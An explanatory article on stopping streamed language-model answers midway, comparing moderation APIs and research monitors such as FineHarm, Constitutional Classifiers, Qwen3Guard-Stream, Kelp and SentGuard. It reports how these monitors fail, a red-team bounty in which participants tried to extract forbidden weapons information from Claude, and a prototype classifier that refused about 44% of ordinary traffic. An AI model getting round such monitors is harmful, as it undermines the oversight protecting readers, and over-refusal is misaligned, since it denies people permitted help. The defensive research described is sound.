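# Stopping language model responses midway: real-time moderation and the limits of detecting hallucinations during generation

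## How a streamed answer is produced and where it can be checked

Real-time moderation means checking a language model's answer while the model is still writing it, and stopping the answer if the check finds something wrong. Language models are the programs that write the text in chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these products show an answer a few words at a time as the model writes it, so a reader may be halfway through a dangerous recipe or an invented court case before the full answer can be checked.

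Developers have tried stopping the model while it writes, holding text back until a sentence or the full answer is complete, reading signals inside the model that may indicate an error, and comparing the model's statements with outside sources. The first two methods come from moderating abusive and dangerous text. The other two are used mainly against hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

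### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the model as generating each response token tᵢ conditioned on the prompt P and the tokens t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ that it has already written. At step i, a monitor (any classifier that scores a response for harm or falsehood) can read only the part of the response generated so far.

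OpenAI's streaming guide for developers includes an example in which a model tells a joke. The joke arrives in pieces, starting with "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust", "atoms" and a question mark. It has ten words but takes twelve pieces because the punctuation arrives separately.

By default, OpenAI's service generates the entire output before it sends anything, so long answers mean a long wait. Streaming sends each piece as the model produces it, so the reader can start almost at once, although the model takes just as long to finish.

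The drawback is that software can wipe streamed text from a screen, but it can't take back what the reader has already understood or copied, or undo what another program has done with it. OpenAI's guide also notes that partial completions may be harder to evaluate than complete ones, so streaming could make moderation harder however fast the monitor runs.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest place to check is the prompt. A check there exposes the reader to nothing, since no answer exists yet, but it can only judge the request, which does not establish whether the response will be harmful. In the dataset that Li and colleagues built, 6,091 of the 18,768 responses to harmful prompts were benign, and 160 harmful responses came from prompts that were not harmful. Those proportions reflect how the researchers assembled the data, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

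A monitor can also run alongside the model and produce a new score after every token. Anthropic has run classifiers on the streamed responses of its Claude models since Claude 4, according to its *Handle streaming refusals*.

A third option is to check the text in chunks. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the default mode of its Azure service, which holds each chunk in a buffer, hidden from the reader, until a filter has checked it. The service then either releases the chunk or blocks it and returns an error. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar default, which *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes as adding some delay in return for better accuracy.

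Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, which sends tokens immediately, before the filter has checked them. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will flag offending content within about 1,000 characters of where it appears, or roughly 170 English words. In one of its sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the words begin to appear. The checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm all return safe results before a check for copyrighted text ends the stream. Microsoft recommends the buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for internal tools and creative writing. When Microsoft announced the asynchronous mode in November 2023, only approved customers could use it, but any customer can now turn it on.

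The last place to check is the finished answer, when the most text is available. If the answer has already streamed, the check comes too late to keep the reader from seeing it. Withholding the answer until the check is done avoids this but makes the reader wait.

### What can follow an alarm

The simplest response is to halt generation before the model has finished. When Anthropic's classifiers do this, the stream closes with a "refusal" label and, usually, the policy area concerned, such as cyber harm. If the model itself declines a request, the refusal arrives as ordinary prose instead, while an input check rejects the request with an error code.

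Stopping a response midway leaves partial text that developers must handle. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells them to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it, and Microsoft advises those who use its asynchronous mode to redact text already on the screen. Withdrawing text this way works less well if the reader has already read it. Showing an error or a warning in place of the text avoids this problem, but requires a buffer to hold the text until it has been checked.

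The service can also hand the request to another model, which is called fallback. If the request is streamed, the partial text stays in place and Anthropic's second model continues from it. Otherwise, the service discards the partial text and the second model answers without seeing it.

The system can instead flag the response for a log or a human reviewer and let it through. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic decisions to block. The reason it gives is that a model's refusal can itself be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing the model is refusing to do.

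### How to measure a monitor

Most monitors return a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks 100 responses, of which 10 are harmful, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of bad items in the material, is 10 in 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of bad items that the monitor catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8 of 17, or about 47%.

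When harmful responses are rare, a monitor that flags 80% of them and 10% of harmless responses still raises more false alarms than correct ones. The share of alarms that are false rises as harmful responses become rarer.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful responses. Suppose a higher threshold flags 6 of the harmful responses and 3 of the acceptable ones. Precision rises to 67% and the false positive rate drops to about 3%, but recall falls to 60%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 59% for the results in the table and 63% at the higher threshold. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a needless interruption, which F1 doesn't measure.

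AUC measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one. For example, pairing each of 10 harmful responses with each of 90 acceptable ones gives 900 pairs. If the harmful response has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a monitor with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when bad items are rare.

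Commercial systems handle these choices differently. Microsoft sorts text in its four harm categories into four severity levels, from safe to high, and customers choose the level above "safe" at which filtering starts. OpenAI returns raw scores and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. The same threshold may give different error rates after an upgrade.

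### Harmful text and false text

To decide whether a response gives prohibited advice on shoplifting, a monitor needs the exchange and a written policy that prohibits such advice. OpenAI's moderation model works this way, scoring text against thirteen categories that cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and instruction in illicit acts. None of the categories covers falsehood. OpenAI's safety guidance for developers likewise lists inaccurate information and offensive output as separate limitations of language models.

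A monitor's accuracy depends a good deal on the policy it applies. Researchers at the French AI company Mistral point out that material suitable for a cybersecurity tool could be harmful on a mental health platform, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. A monitor with the wrong policy will misjudge such material even if it processes the text correctly.

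Toxicity is a narrow category of harmful text. The creators of Perspective, the best-known toxicity classifier, define it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Polite instructions for building a bomb would not count as toxic under this definition. Ai2, a research institute, concluded that toxicity and safety are related but distinct after comparing Perspective with Llama Guard, a broader safety classifier from Meta. Their scores were correlated, but Perspective was better at detecting explicit toxicity and hate speech, while Llama Guard could detect subtler problems, such as a link to an inappropriate website.

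False text is a different problem because it can read just like true text. The Sydney Harbour Bridge, for example, opened in 1932. A sentence that gives the year as 1923 is false, but it is as fluent and polite as the correct version and breaks no content policy. To detect the error, a monitor needs evidence from outside the text, either from a reference source or from some trace inside the model that the date was a guess.

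Moderation and fact-checking overlap somewhat. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers, has a category for politically sensitive topics, which OVHcloud's *Safety first* describes as covering false information about governments, historical events or public figures that is "demonstrably untrue". No classifier can apply that rule from the exchange alone. Still, the text and the policy are enough to judge most harm categories, but almost never enough to identify factual errors.

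### Moderators built for finished text

Today's monitors grew out of tools for moderating what people write online. Google's Jigsaw unit released Perspective in 2017 to help publishers manage comment sections. Jigsaw trained the first version on 17 million comments from *The New York Times*, with the moderators' ratings, and on more than 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each reviewed by ten crowdworkers. Fast Company reported in 2023 that Jigsaw was handling about 500 million requests a day by 2021.

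Some of those requests came in sudden spikes. AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google itself, had begun using Perspective to measure how toxic their models' output was. Lucy Vasserman, the tool's lead engineer, was wary of this use because Jigsaw had designed the tool around "humans talking to humans" and Perspective's errors might pass into the models.

Those errors were well known by then. In 2017 Fortune reported that the tool rated the phrase "I am a gay black woman" as toxic, a kind of false positive that mostly affects the people the tool was supposed to protect. A person familiar with Jigsaw explained that comments containing such phrases often also contained swear words or other offensive language, so the classifier had learned to associate the two.

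Jigsaw is closing Perspective, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate. It says AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a web service that classifies text submitted by developers, is still available and free. Its current model also accepts images. OpenAI dates the underlying version to September 2024 and says it improved accuracy across forty languages. Developers can now request moderation scores together with a generated answer. This doesn't change how the model generates the answer, and in a streamed response the scores arrive only after the full output is available, too late to stop it midway. A developer who wants to stop an answer midway has to submit fragments separately and accept scores based on incomplete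 text.

Llama Guard, by contrast, is a language model that Meta built for conversations with models and introduced in 2023. According to the page *Llama Guard* in Mozilla.ai's documentation, the third version takes the user's prompt, optionally the response, and a list of fourteen hazard categories, then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply. The fourth version has 12 billion parameters and, NVIDIA notes, also handles images.

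Llama Guard is still available but has fallen behind newer models. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page was still up in May 2026, but Groq, a company that runs other developers' models as a service, had shut the model down on its platform that March. Groq's *Model Deprecation* page directs users to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b instead. In Mistral's tests, Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 69.1% across text benchmarks, against 84.9% for both the OpenAI model and Mistral's own Shieldstral. Mistral was grading a competitor, so the exact gap may not be reliable, but newer models from three other companies also scored above 83%.

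The newer models also drop the fixed list of categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that applies a developer-written policy supplied at the time of the check. Shieldstral takes plain-language questions, such as whether a text promotes violence, and computes a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". With either model, an operator can change the rules without retraining.

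But a more flexible policy doesn't solve the problem of unfinished text. Li and colleagues class Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard as "full detection" because all three expect complete text. Some developers have used such classifiers on streams anyway. Li and colleagues cite Protect AI and Guardrails AI, whose tools treat the partial response at each step as if it were complete. The classifier then has to process the same opening words repeatedly. It also tends to flag problems late, because it was trained to judge complete texts and is more accurate with more text. Monitors trained for streaming are an attempt to fix this mismatch between training and use.

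## The case for stopping a harmful response while it is being written

Stopping a harmful response midway could spare readers most of the harm without making everyone wait for a check on the finished response. Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor to do this. It scores each token as the model writes it and stops the response once enough tokens look harmful.

Stopping early should also save computation, because the model doesn't have to write the rest of the answer. Monitoring can take less computation too if the monitor is built for streaming. If a developer instead resubmits the whole answer so far to a full-response classifier after every 32 tokens, the classifier will have processed 16,896 tokens by the end of a 1,024-token answer. A streaming monitor would have processed 1,024. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) timed both approaches with their own classifiers in the *Qwen3Guard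 Technical Report*. The streaming version's running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while the time for repeated checks grew much faster.

Stopping harmful responses early saves little text when few responses are harmful. If one response in 100 is harmful, all are equally long, and the monitor stops each harmful one after 18% of its length, the model writes about 0.8% less text. But the monitor has to run on all 100 responses, and even the lightest monitors described below add roughly 1% to 2% to the running time. The main reasons to stop early are therefore to spare readers the harmful text and the wait.

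### Labelling harm word by word

A monitor for unfinished text needs training examples that show which parts of a response are harmful, but most safety datasets only label the response as a whole. Li and colleagues built the FineHarm dataset to provide such examples. They took about 38,000 labelled responses from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to write more harmful ones. They then used a vote among Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard to judge whether each new response was harmful.

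Next, a language model split the responses into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or benign. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response only if it had none. This left 29,082 of about 43,600 responses, of which 12,837 (44%) were harmful. The filtering removes labelling errors, but probably also many borderline responses, which a monitor is most likely to get wrong.

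The word labels follow a simple rule based on parts of speech. In a harmful sentence, nouns, verbs and adjectives are labeled harmful, while function words such as prepositions and conjunctions are labeled benign. If "Put the stolen phones in a bag" is a harmful sentence, then "put", "stolen", "phones" and "bag" are all labeled harmful, though only "stolen" suggests anything wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may miss nuances of meaning and context.

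The researchers chose part-of-speech labels after trying two alternatives. One compared how probable each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, and marked the words with large differences. The other asked a language model to delete words until the text became harmless. The researchers trained a small version of the monitor on each set of labels and measured its macro F1, the average of its F1 on harmful responses and its F1 on benign ones. It scored 89.9 with the probability labels, 92.8 with the deletion labels and 97.9 with the part-of-speech labels. The part-of-speech labels produced the best classifier of whole responses, but the comparison doesn't establish that they mark the right words.

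### Training the token scores

The monitor is a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues replaced the layer that normally chooses the next word with two scorers. The token scorer gives each token a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the prompt and the response up to that token. The response scorer gives the whole response a single score, based on the model's internal state at the last token.

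Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. The loss here is

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

L_tok compares the token scores with the word labels, and L_hol compares the response score with the label of the whole response. Both use binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the correct label, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. The weight α balances these two losses, and β weights the remaining term.

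L_logic makes the two scorers agree with each other. A harmful response should contain at least one harmful token, so the formula uses c_hol, the response score, and c_tok, the highest of the token scores:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok)

Suppose the response score is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2. The expression in brackets is then 0.28, and the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the expression rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09. Training therefore raises at least one token score in any response scored as harmful. But when the response score is 0.1 and the highest token score is 0.9, the loss is only 0.01, so the formula barely penalizes the high token score. The monitor has to learn from L_tok not to flag harmless responses.

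An experiment without L_logic fits this reading. The 7B monitor missed more harmful responses (recall fell from 97.2% to 92.4%) but raised fewer false alarms (precision rose from 97.1% to 99.0%).

After training, the researchers remove the response scorer, which needs the response's last token to work. Only the token scorer runs while the model writes.

### The delay-k rule

A single high score is weak evidence, since a word such as "kill" can appear in advice about closing a frozen program. Li and colleagues' delay-k rule halts the response only when k tokens have reached the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the first eight tokens of a response get these scores:

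| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Tokens at 0.7 or above so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The monitor halts the response at token 3 with k = 1 and at token 7 with k = 3. If token 3 was a false alarm and the response would have ended harmlessly at token 5, the reader gets the full answer only with k = 3. If the harm did begin at token 3, k = 3 lets four more tokens through.

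On FineHarm, increasing k raised precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues leave the choice of k to the operator, but suggest a small k for children's services, where missing harmful content is the worse mistake, and a larger one for customer service, where needless interruptions drive users away. For the 7B monitor, k = 4 with a threshold of 0.7 gave the best balance.

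The count never resets, so the same k becomes stricter as answers get longer. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one token in 1,000, at random. With k = 3, it would halt about 8% of harmless 1,000-token answers but about 76% of harmless 4,000-token answers. Real errors tend to cluster, so they won't match these figures exactly, but an operator who tunes k on short chat replies should expect more false alarms on long reports.

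### How well the monitor works

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on complete FineHarm responses and tested each one on both complete and partial responses. In the partial test, they gave the classifier the text so far after every token and used delay-k to decide when to stop. The table shows macro F1.

| Base model | Classifier on complete responses | Same classifier on partial responses | Streaming Content Monitor |
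|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.4 | 93.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The 7B classifier's score falls from 92.8 to 78.6 when it judges partial responses, while the monitor of the same size scores 97.5. The main problem in this test was false alarms, whereas Li and colleagues had argued that classifiers trained on complete text would stop harmful responses too late. The 7B classifier caught 98% of harmful responses but also flagged 37% of benign ones, even with a threshold of 0.9 and k set to 10.

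On short fragments, the 7B classifier may have been reacting to the topic of the request and little else. It performed almost exactly as well as a rule that ignores the response and flags every answer to a harmful prompt. On FineHarm, that rule would catch 99% of harmful responses, flag 37% of benign ones and reach a macro F1 of about 78.

The 7B row also makes the monitor look better than it should, because the largest full-response classifier unexpectedly did worse than all the smaller ones. The 1.5B classifier's 98.2 is the highest score in the table. The results support the claim that a streaming monitor can match a full-response check on this data, but not that it is better.

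The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It caught about half within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is about 75 words. The 18% is measured from the start of the response rather than from where the harm begins, so it is unclear how many of those words were harmful.

The high precision also depends on a dataset that is 44% harmful. At its chosen settings, the 7B monitor flags about 2.3% of benign responses. If 100 of 10,000 responses were harmful, it would catch 97 of them and interrupt about 226 harmless ones, so roughly 70% of its alarms would be false.

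The monitor scored lower on other data. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a rival monitor from Alibaba's AAIG group, retested the 7B version on eight sets of responses. Its F1 was 0.97 on FineHarm but averaged 0.78 across all eight, with a low of 0.59 on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Five other safety classifiers scored 0.96 or more on FineHarm, so it may be an easy test. The group had a reason to want its competitors to look weak, but Li and colleagues themselves warned that the monitor might miss harm or raise false alarms where its training data had gaps.

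### Predicting the whole answer from its opening

Anthropic's approach does not need labels for individual words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples for each item on the list to train two classifiers, one that checks the prompt and another that checks the output as it streams.

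After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. To train it, Sharma and colleagues gave every partial response the label of the full one. For a response of T tokens, they summed the binary cross-entropy over all T partial responses, from the first token to the finished text. They also added a next-token prediction term to the loss to reduce overfitting.

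If a response opens with a textbook definition and ends with forbidden instructions, FineHarm labels the definition benign, while Anthropic's method labels it harmful. Anthropic's classifier therefore has to learn which openings tend to lead to harm. When harmless and harmful responses start with the same words, the loss is lowest if the classifier's score for that opening equals the share of those responses that turned out harmful. The classifier can therefore give a warning before the reader has seen anything dangerous, but it can also cut off a harmless answer because it starts like a harmful one.

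Sharma and colleagues also had to allow for the fact that a halt can't be undone. During training, they gradually replaced each of the classifier's scores with the highest score so far, so that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 became 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. The classifier is then penalized at every later token for a brief spike in a harmless response, because in use one spike is enough to end the answer. They made the change gradually because training on the highest score from the start can be unstable.

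Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, although Claude did reveal some harmful information. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service, which made it useless as a product.

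A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. Its classifiers used a smaller model, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was larger for chemistry questions. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the model blocked 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The human testers had worked only on the prototype, and nobody had repeated their tests on this version.

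It is also hard to say how much of the protection came from stopping responses midway. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' attempts, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The prompt classifier accounts for most of the drop, but the output classifier might have caught many of the same attempts if the researchers had added it first.

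A software bug during testing showed how much it matters to stop a response quickly. The bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. One report at first seemed to describe a successful attack on the whole system, but the researchers traced its success to those extra tokens.

### Finding the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming model in the Qwen3Guard family, uses labels that change partway through a response. Zhao and colleagues already had responses labelled as safe, "controversial" (harmful in some contexts or under some policies) or unsafe. They used two automated tests to find the token at which each controversial or unsafe response became so.

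For the first test, the researchers cut the response off after a given token and had several language models continue it in different ways. If the full-response version of Qwen3Guard labeled at least 85% of the completed texts unsafe or controversial (17 out of 20, for example), the token became a candidate. They chose 85% because it agreed well with human judgments in a pilot.

This test alone would often place the boundary too early. A response about shoplifting might open by remarking that shops lose billions to theft each year, which is harmless even if most continuations would go on to give bad advice. The second test therefore used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to classify whether the text so far was already unsafe, with instructions not to guess what would follow. The boundary is the first token that meets both conditions. Every token from there on gets the label of the full response,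 and all earlier tokens are labeled safe.

Zhao and colleagues thus give less weight to predictions than Anthropic does. They label an opening that will probably lead to harm "safe" until the text itself becomes harmful. This should interrupt fewer harmless answers, but it makes stopping a response before any harm appears less likely.

Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. This rule, with the same threshold of 0.7, would ignore token 3 in the scores above and stop at token 7, as delay-k does with k = 3. Unlike delay-k, it doesn't add up isolated false flags over a long answer, but it can miss harm that shows up only in scattered tokens.

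Zhao and colleagues report that judging partial text lowers F1 by about two points. On English responses, for example, the 4B streaming version averaged 81.8, compared with 83.7 for the full-response version. Both averages are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted controversial items as either safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gave the better score. *PGuard* always counted these items as unsafe and found a wider gap between the 8B versions, with an average of 83.0 for streaming and 86.6 for full-response.

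To test the timing, human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first alarm fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. This measure is more informative than a percentage of the response's length because it compares the alarm with where the harm starts. The monitor had more difficulty with responses that included the model's reasoning, the often rambling notes some models write before they answer. It detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such responses.

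Zhao and colleagues also tested having the model rewrite a flagged response instead of stopping it. Their system held back 40 tokens at a time. When the monitor flagged the text, the system returned to an earlier point and had the model try again, up to five times. The share of responses to harmful prompts that a judge model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and quality ratings rose too. Readers waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. Rewriting gives them a usable answer instead of a fragment, but it brings back part of the delay that streaming monitors are supposed to avoid.

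According to the report, the streaming version is less reliable with phrases whose meaning depends on what comes next, and it may make more errors in less common languages or on unfamiliar material.

### Reusing the model's own activations

The Streaming Content Monitor, Anthropic's output classifier and Qwen3Guard-Stream are separate language models, so they have to process text that the chat model has already processed. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by attaching a small classifier to the chat model. The classifier reads the chat model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it handles each token. The classifier has 20 million parameters, compared with billions in the other monitors, and leaves the chat model unchanged. Writing 1,024 tokens took 23.1 seconds with Kelp and 22.7 seconds without it, an increase of 1.9%.

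Kelp keeps a running memory of the evidence for harm. At each token it forms a candidate memory from the new activations and some of the old memory, and then mixes the two:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

The weight z, between 0 and 1, depends on the token. Suppose, for simplicity, that the memory is a single number, with an old value of 0.2 and a candidate value of 0.9. An informative token might have a z of 0.8, which raises the memory to 0.76, while an ambiguous token might have a z of 0.1, which raises it only to 0.27. Kelp then pushes the memory slightly further in the direction it is already moving, to try to anticipate rising risk, and converts the result into a score for the token.

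Li, Wu and colleagues, like Anthropic, had labels only for whole responses, but unlike Anthropic they assumed that a harmful response starts out benign. They trained Kelp to score the first ten tokens of every response as benign and the last ten according to the response's label. Between these, the loss penalises scores that jump around or fall after they have risen. For a harmful response, the intended pattern is a low score that rises when the harm begins and stays high. The labels don't mark where the harm begins, so Kelp has to learn this from many responses.

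The researchers measured F1 on answers to WildGuard prompts, first using the score at the final token and then counting an alarm at any token. With the running memory but ordinary training on the final token, Kelp scored 0.84 by the first measure and only 0.51 by the second. The special loss raised the second figure to 0.83. A classifier can therefore be accurate about finished responses and still work poorly for stopping them midway. This comparison shows that more clearly than Li and colleagues' table because only the training changes, not the classifier's design.

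A common way to score streaming monitors is to count a response as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm at any token. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a monitor that needs no token labels, scores the Streaming Content Monitor, Kelp and Qwen3Guard-Stream this way. Under this method, a single false alarm is enough to misclassify a harmless response. But the method ignores timing, so an alarm on the last token of a harmful response counts the same as one on the fifth.

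A related problem affects Kelp's most striking result. In one comparison, Kelp reduced a model's share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0% with hardly any loss of general helpfulness. But Li, Wu and colleagues calculated the 2.0% by replacing every flagged response with a standard refusal. In a real stream, the reader would already have seen everything before the alarm. The figure therefore reflects how many harmful responses Kelp detected, and is weak evidence of how much harmful text it kept from readers.

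The same researchers criticised earlier work, including FineHarm, for testing on stored responses from other models. They argue that a monitor attached to one model should be tested on that model's own writing, so they collected 268,000 prompts and responses from ten open models and had another language model, Kimi-K2, label them. Kelp for Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when they trained it on text from the larger Qwen3-14B as when they used Qwen3-8B's own text. It did noticeably worse when they used text from Meta's Llama 3.1. Kelp also needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through a web service usually doesn't have. A separate monitor such as Li and colleagues' needs only the text.

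*PGuard*, from the same Alibaba group, extends the idea by combining activations from several layers. Its best version averaged an F1 of 0.860 on finished text responses, close to the 0.866 of the full-response Qwen3Guard but behind the 0.881 of YuFeng-XGuard, another full-response classifier. Of the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. It added 0.8% to 2.3% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. It flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of the responses in samples of ordinary, harmless conversation.

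## The case for waiting until a sentence or the whole answer is complete

A token-level monitor can halt a response within a few words, but the meaning of those words often depends on what follows. An answer that begins "You can mix bleach with ammonia" looks like dangerous advice until it continues "only if you want to end up in hospital". A monitor that scores every token has to score the opening before the model has generated the rest.

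Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for reliable decisions. They say token-level monitors give unstable verdicts, raise frequent false alarms and have to run far too often. A full-response check has all the context but comes too late. As a compromise, they check one sentence at a time, which delays the text by a fraction of a second.

Even a simple word filter can change its result as more text arrives. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) gives the example of a rule that matches the word "cat" but not "cats". The rule matches when the text so far ends in "cat", and stops matching if the next letter is an "s".

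Holding text back for checking makes the verdict more reliable only if the chunk ends where the meaning is complete. Frost's filter checks each chunk before release, but it judges the text wherever the chunk happens to end. In one example, it blocks a text for containing both "color" and "shape", although the next letter could have turned "shape" into "shapes".

### A buffer for one sentence

SentGuard places a buffer between the chat model and the reader. Once the chat model has written its first sentence into the buffer, SentGuard reads the user's request and the answer so far, and classifies the answer as safe, uncertain or unsafe while the chat model writes the second sentence. If the verdict is "safe", the reader sees the first sentence and SentGuard moves on to the next. If it is "unsafe", the system stops or revises the answer before the reader sees the offending sentence. Operators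 can choose whether "uncertain" also counts as an alarm.

SentGuard's chunks can be shorter than a sentence. The software ends a chunk at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so the average chunk has only about ten tokens. If the bleach warning had a comma after "ammonia", SentGuard would evaluate the first half alone. The software also makes no exception for abbreviations or decimal numbers, so it would split "Dr. Smith" and "2.5 grams".

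Yu and colleagues built the StreamSafe dataset to train the monitor, a Qwen3 language model with 4 billion parameters. StreamSafe contains about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones. Some come from simulated harmful requests, to which language models wrote both safe and unsafe answers. The rest come from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset.

For each unsafe answer, the annotations identify the first sentence with clear evidence of harm. The researchers cut the answer at up to two points before that sentence and labelled the resulting openings safe. They also cut it at up to three points from that sentence onward, and labelled those versions and the full answer unsafe. The label therefore changes where the harm begins, as it does with Qwen3Guard-Stream.

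When trained only on full conversations, SentGuard caught 61% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest, an existing test set, within the first two chunks. Adding partial conversations to the training data raised this to 89%. Replacing the base model with others of 3 to 30 billion parameters hardly changed the results on StreamSafe. Much of SentGuard's performance therefore seems to come from training on unfinished text, and token-level monitors can be trained this way too.

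### SentGuard against other monitors

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with other monitors on StreamSafe and four existing test sets. SentGuard had an advantage on StreamSafe because its training data came from the same source, so the table averages only the other four. A safe response counts as wrongly flagged if the monitor flags it at any chunk, and SentGuard's "uncertain" verdicts count as flags.

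| Monitor | Designed to judge | Unsafe responses caught within two chunks | Safe responses wrongly flagged | F1 on full responses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SentGuard, 4B | Sentences | 90.7% | 8.1% | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | Tokens | 77.8% | 8.5% | – |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Full responses | 84.3% | 11.8% | 86.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | Full responses | 84.7% | 16.6% | 86.5 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Full responses | 65.0% | 7.7% | 78.0 |

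SentGuard caught more unsafe responses early than Qwen3Guard-Stream did, with about the same share of false alarms. It also had the highest average F1 on full responses, at 88.7, when the average included StreamSafe. Without StreamSafe, it scored slightly below Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, so the evidence that it is the best at classifying full responses is weak.

The comparison also doesn't show that checking sentences works better than checking tokens. Every monitor received each answer one chunk at a time, and the monitors differed in size and training data. A fairer test would run the same monitor after every token, after every sentence and at the end of the answer. The results do suggest that a monitor can wait for a short chunk and still stop a response early. SentGuard raised its first alarm after 5% to 27% of an unsafe response, depending on the test set.

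### How long the sentence buffer takes

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying stored answers, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 chunks. One SentGuard check took 36 milliseconds. If the chat model paused for each check, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds to the answer.

SentGuard avoids most of this delay because the chat model keeps writing during each check. At 160 tokens per second, the model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so SentGuard finishes checking one chunk before the next is written. Only the check on the last chunk adds delay, and it takes 36 milliseconds, the same as one check on the full answer. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a chunk slightly faster than SentGuard can check one, and the added delay grows to about 0.1 seconds.

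The reader would notice the delay from a much slower monitor. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents a monitor that forecasts harm, notes that buffered text then appears at roughly the monitor's pace instead of the model's.

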